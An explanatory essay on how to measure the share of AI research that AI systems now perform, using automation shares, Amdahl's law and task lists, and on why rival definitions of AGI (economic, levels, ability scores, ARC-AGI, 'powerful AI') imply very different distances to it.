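# How much of AI research can AI do, and how far away is AGI?

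## What AI research consists of and what "share automated" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development, or AI research for short, is the work of building and improving AI systems, from choosing ideas to writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The companies that do it at the largest scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now give part of this work to their own AI systems. Many of these systems work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps and using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

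Several groups are trying to estimate the automation share, the fraction of AI research that AI does. Its value depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or output, and the results can differ by a factor of four for the same researcher in the same week.

### The stages of the work

AI research has no standard job description. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found little data on which activities make up AI research. The research institute Epoch AI made an early attempt to ask the researchers themselves in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a task list modelled on O\*NET, the US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. The list has six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse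 and communicate.

A team might suspect that a stricter filter on its training data would make a model better at mathematics. It first decides whether the idea deserves scarce computing time ahead of other ideas. It then designs a test in which it will train one small model on the filtered data and another on the old data, and compare their scores on a set of mathematics problems. Next, it writes the filter and the training code. While the models train, someone watches for machine failures or an error that stops falling, and gets training back on course. The team then has to determine whether, say, a two-point gap between the models comes from the filter or from chance. Finally, it writes a memo for the people who choose what goes into the company's next large model.

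At most companies, research scientists and research engineers share these stages. Scientists, as Toner and colleagues describe them, come up with hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and divide up computing power. Engineers write the code, fix bugs, keep experiments from crashing and assemble datasets. AI has so far helped most with engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that the company's agents produced for its researchers by Epoch AI's six stages. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. However, planning would look small in a count of text even if AI did all of it, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence,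 while the code for a single experiment may fill many pages.

The share automated also depends on which activities count as AI research. A company has to raise money, hire people and buy or rent hardware before anyone can train a model. Toner and colleagues leave these functions out of the core work, as most task lists do. Counting them would give a lower automation share from the same facts.

### Why anyone wants the number

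The main reason is a possible feedback loop. If AI systems do useful work on their successors, those successors may be better at the same work and may in turn build even better systems. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, though some writers, including the AI Security Institute, use the term only when no human has to step in. Toner and colleagues quote I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the modern version, in which AI that speeds up AI research leads to runaway progress.

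The loop can exist without running away. To run away, each round of improvement has to yield enough to drive the next, but ideas may get harder to find or computing power may run short. People may also remain necessary for some step, which would limit the speed of the whole loop. The automation share is meant to show how much of the loop still depends on people. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop saw the early stages of Good's loop in today's use of AI. Others compared it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also made programmers much faster but did not set off an intelligence explosion.

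The share also matters for human control of AI. As AI does more of the work, researchers review and understand less of it and have less time to notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives public visibility as the reason for publishing the share of the company's AI research that AI does, alongside figures on how well people oversee its agents.

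The share of AI research that is automated has also become a gauge of overall AI progress. Companies used to describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but there is no agreement on what would count. Research automation looks more concrete because the work already exists and people can list it. OpenAI has set targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it says it has reached, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the day of that announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote of recursive self-improvement at OpenAI: "I think it's their new AGI." Epoch AI complains that forecasters have mostly extended trends in easily measured quantities, such as computing power, although they care about how close AI is to doing AI research.

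A measure of the share automated has to make sense for values between zero and full automation. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, argues that automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and is in some sense already under way. If so, the values in between are the ones that matter for now, and they are also the hardest to interpret.

### One week, several shares

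Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on coding, 8 on running experiments, 6 on deciding what to do next, and 6 on reviewing results. Now suppose an AI system does all the coding instantly. For comparison, suppose it took over the deciding instead.

| | AI takes over coding | AI takes over deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 25% | 25% |
| Share of hours | 50% | 15% |
| Share of code | 100% | 0% |
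| Time for the same work | 20 hours | 34 hours |
| Speed-up | 2 times | about 1.2 times |

All the figures in the first column are correct, so a company could use this researcher's work to impress investors by announcing that AI writes all of its code, or to calm a regulator by saying that AI has automated a quarter of its research tasks.

Another weakness of the share of tasks is that it depends on how finely the work is divided. If coding is split into writing, testing, debugging and documenting, AI now does four tasks out of seven, or 57%, though nothing about the week has changed. Epoch AI's rule is to split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That is sensible, but it still leaves much to the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

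Measuring the share in hours becomes ambiguous when AI does work that no person would have done. An employee of an AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Language models also grade other models' answers and filter training data at a huge scale. AI probably already does most of AI research, and has for some time, if one counts the hours that people would have needed to do all that grading, but the grading adds very little to AI's share if one counts only the hours that people used to spend.

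The share automated also depends on what counts as AI having "done" a task. In the toy example, the AI needs no help. At OpenAI, over a recent six-month period, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Anyone calculating a percentage must first decide whether to credit such tasks to the AI, the human or both.

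Published figures depend on these choices. Google's parent company says that AI generates 50% of new code at Google (cited in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures measure different things. Google's is a share of new code, while Anthropic's is a share of all its AI R&D work and counts only work that the AI leads, not work where it merely assists. The same company could truthfully report both figures, so they don't show that Google has automated twice as much as Anthropic.

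### Amdahl's law

The speed-ups in the table follow from a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's name is attached to, after an argument he made in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let f be the share of working time that a new tool affects, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f, and the affected part now takes f/s. The speed-up of the whole job is the old time divided by the new:

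speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

For the researcher whose coding became instant, f is 0.5 and s is infinite, so f/s is zero and the overall speed-up is 1/0.5, or 2. If AI made coding only ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. An imperfect tool can therefore provide most of the benefit, and no improvement to it can raise the overall speed-up above 2.

If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the 40-hour week shrinks to 7.6 hours, with 4 hours of untouched work and 3.6 hours of accelerated work. The work gets done about 5.3 times as fast, and the untouched tenth of the job now takes up more than half of the remaining time. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will likewise take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, the steps that limit total speed however fast the rest becomes.

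| Share of time affected (f) | Part becomes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

As the right-hand column shows, raising the share of hours automated from zero to 50% doubles the speed of the work, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. Someone who watched only the share would overrate the early gains and could miss the later ones.

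The first of two easily overlooked conditions is that f must be a share of the *old* hours, before AI sped up any tasks. A survey of how researchers spend their time today would show that the accelerated tasks, which used to take 90% of their hours, now take only 47%. Putting 0.47 into the formula would badly underestimate the effect.

The formula also assumes that the amount and mix of work stay the same, but both change in practice. Reviewing the machine's code might take the researcher five extra hours. The week's work would then take 25 hours, and the speed-up would fall from 2 to 1.6, even though every share in the table stayed the same. People also do more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.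 With a fixed mix of work, that could only happen if coding had once filled at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, they now write code that they would once have skipped, or a line of code is worth less than it was. Kwa's own models let the mix shift but assume that code is as good and as concise as before. He estimates from them that the gain per researcher is more than twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

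*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2026) builds a more general model on three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's formula represents the first two as f and s. It assumes bottlenecks are as strong as possible, because every hour of work that AI doesn't do still has to be done.

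### What AI could do, what it does, and what difference it makes

Evidence about research automation comes in three kinds, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another. Tests show what AI could do, and company records show what people use it for. Measuring what difference AI makes to the research requires a third kind.

An AI that can do a task may still go unused because it fits badly into the way a team works, or because nobody trusts its output enough to skip the checking. AI can also speed up research more than tests of ability would suggest, because a company can automate the chores that take up its researchers' time without having any system that could do a whole project. In the 40-hour week, an AI that handled only coding and running experiments would free 28 hours and make the work 3.3 times faster, yet it would fail any test of independent research. Its weakness at deciding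 and reviewing would still limit the speedup to 3.3 times, so the essay title *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* overstates the case.

Use and difference are even easier to mix up. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agent-workdays are the total hours that agents were active, divided by eight. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end therefore adds a full workday to the count, yet Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. In a second post that November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI listed agent usage under inputs. Probably better evidence of a difference is the first post's report that fewer researchers were coming to the office hours where colleagues helped them fix broken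 experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

One of two measures of the difference AI makes is uplift, which is how many times more a researcher achieves with AI than without it. In the example, uplift is 2 if the researcher spends the 20 free hours on more of the same work and the extra work is as useful as the old. Making a chart in one hour instead of ten is a tenfold gain in speed, but it adds little value if nobody needed the chart. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about this distinction, separating the speed of tasks from the value of what people produced.

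Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause. An uplift of 2 for every researcher in a company need not double the pace at which its models improve, because experiments also wait for computing power. The pace can also double with no uplift at all if the company buys enough chips. These causes are hard to separate. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with the use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly over the same period. Outsiders also have less evidence to work with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

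## Rival definitions of AGI and the distances they imply

People state the distance to AGI as confidently as they state the share of AI research that AI does, though they have much less to measure, since the share is at least a fraction of work that exists. Even OpenAI's executives disagree about how close AGI is. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's model GPT-6 Astra, one executive expects AGI before the end of 2026, another puts progress at 80%, and a third treats AGI as more of a spiritual idea than a milestone.

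### Four things to agree on

A shared model of the distance to AGI would need four things: one endpoint, one scale, agreement on where today's systems stand on that scale, and agreement on how fast they are moving along it. A marathon runner who has covered 30 of 42 kilometres at five minutes a kilometre has all four, so she knows she will finish in about an hour. The scale's units would also have to be equal in the way kilometres are. If the last ten points take far more work than the first ten, nobody can turn the remaining distance into time.

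Most public argument about AGI is over when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, traces much of the apparent disagreement to differences in definition. Forecasters who give different dates are often predicting different events.

AGI has never had a clear definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable almost anywhere that an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book whose editors put more emphasis on learning to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Definitions based on replacing people at work still compete with those based on learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*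 (2026) recounts that, two decades ago, researchers had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence in general.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They say this one offers a possible yardstick, since economists already measure value, but they also see gaps in it. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system also creates economic value only once someone uses it, so laws or reluctant customers could delay "AGI" without changing the technology. Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by what a system could do if people used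 it.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the share that AI has automated depends on which is counted, as it does for a single researcher's work. The definition also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues guess that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a cruder threshold, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

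Today's systems appear to fall short of the charter's definition, though nobody can say by how much. Astra solved 59.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work. It solved 41.4% of those in AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) describes as closer to real office processes. To convert these success rates into a share of economically valuable work, we would need to know how well the selected tasks represent the economy and what a job is worth when AI can do only 60% of it.

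### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single endpoint. A system's level depends on how it compares with people who have the relevant skill, so for writing English, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level, the system has to meet its threshold on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues also place several earlier definitions among these levels.

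| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Where earlier definitions of AGI fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

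The right-hand column explains much of the confusion. Two people could agree on a system's abilities and place it at level 2, yet disagree about whether AGI has already arrived or is still two levels away.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its competitors at level 1, with level 2 performance at a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. That rating is now out of date, and rating current models as carefully would require the standard set of tasks that the paper left to future work. The distances between levels are also unknown. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system might advance faster once it can learn new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the scheme has only two values for breadth, narrow and general, so it can't express a gradual widening of abilities.

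DeepMind's 2026 work, by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and calculate what percentage of the people the system beats. They would report a percentile for each faculty but no overall score.

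The comparison group has changed, however, from adults skilled at the task in 2023 to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in 2026. A system that matches the median professional translator would be at the 50th percentile by the old standard and probably near the top by the new one. The change has no practical effect yet, because Burnell and colleagues profile only three imaginary systems, and DeepMind has not measured where current systems fall on the scale. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

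### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues measured progress toward AGI, which they define as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and adapted the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Ten broad abilities are worth up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

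| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

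The zero for memory storage means that neither model could retain what it learned from one session to the next, the way a new employee does. Users work around this by pasting long documents into each conversation or connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they mask a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues instead want evaluators to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that a search engine would spoil a test of memory. The two groups could therefore give the same product quite different marks for memory.

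Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills, and some of the weights are odd. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, where the sample task is to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

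People have cited the total much more often than the recommendation. The total is also out of date, because Hendrycks and colleagues list no model newer than GPT-5 on the project's page, even though several generations of models have come out since.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to judging a system by what it already knows how to do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, and published a set of puzzles to test it. ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

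The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan a solution. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. Astra reached 99.95% eight weeks later. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

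Some of that jump may come from the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. Wu regards 62.7% as closer to the model's own ability and 99.9% as the ability of a whole system tuned for the purpose. Both readings are legitimate, though they differ by 37 points.

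With the higher-scoring setup, Astra also learned faster than people by the measure Chollet's definition calls for, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world lacks, and ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. A low score can refute a claim to AGI by showing that a gap remains, but a perfect score shows only that this test can no longer detect the gap. ARC Prize then has to build a harder test, and there is no way to know from the results how many more will follow.

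### Powerful AI and the automated researcher

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can use the tools a remote worker has and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a human.

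Amodei describes an endpoint but gives no scale for measuring progress toward it. A system might prove the required theorems years before it can work independently for weeks, and there is no rule for combining the two requirements. The number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has, so a hardware shortage could delay powerful AI even if the model were ready. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sets a lower bar for the older term, AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and pointed to Claude's coding, which she compares to that of Anthropic's best engineers.

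OpenAI's automated AI researcher is another substitute endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues define a stricter version, "Recursive AI", which does all of AI research and produces markedly better systems without human input. They list it separately from AGI and say that such milestones can arrive in either order. AI research requires neither a sense of rhythm nor a natural speaking voice, both of which count towards their AGI score, so a system could lack them and still automate the research. But most well-educated adults can't do AI research, so a system that exactly matched one of them would be AGI and still be unable to automate it.

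The definition of an automated researcher is ambiguous too. "Without human input" might still allow people to choose the goals, supply the chips or approve the final product, and each allowance brings the endpoint closer. But these disputes are about one kind of work inside a few companies, so they are much easier to settle than disputes about the whole of human cognition.

### Whether AGI is already here

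Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI. Their criterion was generality. Earlier AI systems each did one thing, while these models could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. One could add that no human is good at everything either. *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (Duignan, 2026) reports that an article in *Nature* has since declared the problem of creating AGI solved.

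Morris and colleagues reply that generality has to come with performance. A model that will attempt any calculation but often gets it wrong is in a sense general, but few employers would pay for it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, finds models weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company, and poor at some multi-day tasks that children manage, such as finishing a Pokémon game. The claim about novel research now needs at least an exception for mathematics.

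The argument intensified after Astra's release in September 2026. "Welcome to the AGI era," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalised and checked it, but many took the result as further evidence about Astra.

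Brockman's claim is easier to defend as a way of dating an era than as a measurement. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares it to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many later features. Bauschard himself settles on the term "proto-AGI". Nobody can check a claim about eras until much later, and Brockman acknowledges this when he suggests that people may one day look back on this moment as the beginning.

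Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but answered Huang with ten much harder tasks from a bet. Under the bet, passing eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality.

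Forrester has a point that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. But the charge that Marcus moved the goalposts is weak without evidence that Astra met the definition of AGI he co-wrote. That would take a score of 100, and the project's page lists no score for Astra.

AGI has been here since 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which leaves no distance to estimate, but it has not arrived under the charter's definition or Amodei's. More evidence about Astra would do little to resolve this disagreement. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about what to call it.

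### A mathematician that can't keep a shop

An AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. If a system with this business record could also prove theorems as important as the Navier–Stokes result, the rival definitions would place it at very different distances from AGI.

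| Definition | Where the system stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Short of AGI if its weakness extends to most paid work |
| Levels of AGI | Level 4 or 5 in mathematics; the overall level depends on all its other tasks |
| Ten-ability score | Full marks in mathematics; an unknown deduction for the shop |
| ARC-AGI | No reading, since neither achievement is part of the test |
| Powerful AI | Meets the requirement for theorems, fails at months of independent work |
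| Automated researcher | Depends on whether research needs the judgement that the shop lacked |

On the ten-ability score, this system gets no extra points for proving a famous theorem, because the mathematics test stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had all 10 points for it in 2025. The deduction for failing to run the shop depends on why the system failed. If it forgot what had happened in previous weeks, it could lose up to 10 points for memory storage. If it remembered everything but planned badly, it would lose one point on the planning item, even if the shop did equally badly.

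Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI gets $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million. The shopkeeper fails this test, however good it is at mathematics. Morris and colleagues consider the test too narrow and worry that it would reward a single-minded pursuit of profit.

The shop may be relevant to AI research, because running a shop and running a research programme both involve dividing up a limited budget and noticing when a plan has stopped working. Whether the failure carries over to research has to be tested, and can't be inferred from a system's position on a scale of general intelligence.

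### Why one percentage can't express the distance

In 2026 a reader could find progress toward AGI put at 57% by Hendrycks and colleagues, 80% by the OpenAI executive, and 98% by *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running tally. The tally reached that figure in July, after Google DeepMind released a model that controls a humanoid robot from feet to fingertips. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so the same robot would not have raised their score. The percentages can't be averaged or compared because each measures progress toward a different definition of AGI.

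Settling on a single definition would not be enough to fix this, because even within Hendrycks and colleagues' framework the score depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 68% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics get half the total weight and the other seven abilities share the rest. It falls to 48% if the three kinds of memory get half instead. Both weightings have a sensible rationale.

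Adding up points also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) disputes. A stricter formula would multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, so that one serious failure greatly lowers the total. GPT-5 then gets 0% because it scores zero on memory storage. GPT-4 also gets 0%, so the formula doesn't reflect the enormous improvement between the two models.

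A single score describes people better than it describes AI systems. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element a general factor. An average reveals less about each ability when the abilities are more uneven. GPT-5 had perfect marks in mathematics and zero for remembering the previous day, a combination that would suggest a medical problem in a person.

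The biggest problem with using a score to estimate the distance to AGI is that some points are harder to gain than others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about two and a half years apart and differ by 30 points. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take roughly another three and a half years. But 23 of those points are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, on which the two models have identical scores, so extending each ability's trend separately from the same table implies that AGI will never arrive. The first estimate is probably too simple. The second is certainly too pessimistic, since a single invention that let models keep learning could add many points at once, though the score doesn't measure how close anyone is to that invention.

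A score can still rank models. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it scores at least as high under any choice of weights. That is useful, but people who ask how far away AGI is want much more than a ranking.

### Dropping the term

According to Wu, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the Astra launch and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing. Some researchers have better reasons for wanting to abandon the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities are not general, so a machine that copied them would not be either, and that AI should aim to adapt and specialise beyond human limits. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level" because humans differ from one another and there is no standard set of tasks, agreed way to combine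 abilities, or fixed budget of time or tools for the comparison.

Companies that build AI models also have a conflict of interest when they define AGI. *Pathways to AGI* notes that many definitions come from these companies, and that each tends to become tied to what the company's own model does best. A company can truthfully say it has reached AGI, or that it hasn't yet, by choosing among respectable definitions.

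The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is that it covers a question that narrower measures leave out. A labour ministry needs to know whether AI will be able to do most kinds of work, and it can't learn that from the share of AI research that is automated. Morris and colleagues add that people already refer to AGI in their goals, predictions and warnings about AI, so a clearer definition would improve all of them. New names have not avoided the difficulty of definition so far. Anyone who uses "powerful AI" instead has to decide which fields count and how to compare a machine with a Nobel Prize winner.

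The vagueness of "AGI" does little harm when the word names a broad ambition, but it does when someone attaches a number or a date without stating the definition, the test and the conditions. Lawyers seem to have reached a similar view. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a clause that depended on the arrival of AGI, and Huxiu reports that the companies have replaced it with a fixed term.

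## Task lists rated by degree of automation

The most direct way to estimate how much of AI research is automated is to list its tasks, rate how far AI has taken over each one, and add up the results. Economists usually track automation this way because machines tend to take over tasks rather than whole occupations. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the list, the ratings and the weight given to each task.

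### Eight interviews in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives an early task list. For Epoch AI, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Owen asked what their daily work involved and which parts of it AI might take over within five years.

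The researchers thought the easiest tasks for AI would be writing first versions of code, fixing bugs and monitoring training runs. Choosing a research direction and interpreting results seemed hardest, because both require deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations. It was unclear how easily AI could plan experiments in detail, partly because the researchers disagreed about how formulaic that planning is.

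The tasks that matter most take less time than engineering and debugging, which fill much of the week. Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, though these seem to take little dedicated time. One researcher pointed out that a project on an unimportant topic will be unimportant, however well you carry it out.

Two of them expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect on AI research, and the other four expected better assistants but little full automation. The two optimists have turned out to be the closest, since agents at the leading companies already write code and run experiments, three years before the forecast period ends.

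Owen also found two reasons to be careful about adding tasks up. First, researchers move back and forth between tasks, so a bug in the code can lead to a new hypothesis and then to another experiment. Second, one researcher doubted that automating coding would help with original work at all. They argued that researchers learn which decisions they made by writing the code themselves, and need to know those decisions when something goes wrong. If that is right, automating one task can make the next one harder, and a list of separate ratings doesn't show this.

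### Epoch AI's list

The O\*NET database, the model for Epoch AI's list, is too coarse for rating how much of AI research is automated. Its closest match to an AI researcher is the occupation "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description, so we would learn very little from rating it.

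Epoch AI's list of June 2026 covers only AI research, but in much finer detail. It divides the work into six stages, the stages into subcategories, and the subcategories into a total of more than sixty tasks. The "run" stage, for example, has three subcategories: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service that users see stable. The list is especially detailed about decisions that require "taste", such as whether to use a promising training method at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

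Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented case, an engineer responsible for a training run.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI adds nothing | She watches the graphs herself |
| 1. Marginal | Occasionally convenient, but the work doesn't change | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
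| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI flags odd readings, and she investigates each one |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI traces a fault and drafts two repairs at her request; she chooses one and restarts the run |
| 4. Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to keep the run healthy, and approves the repairs it proposes |
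| 5. Autonomous | Little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy overnight while she sleeps |

The ratings are personal estimates by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote the post. They call the ratings quite subjective and ask researchers at AI companies to correct them. They hope that forecasters could extrapolate the trend in an improved version, which would need better evidence about each task, perhaps from companies' internal tests. They also propose using the task list to sort records of AI use, and OpenAI has since done something similar with its agents' output.

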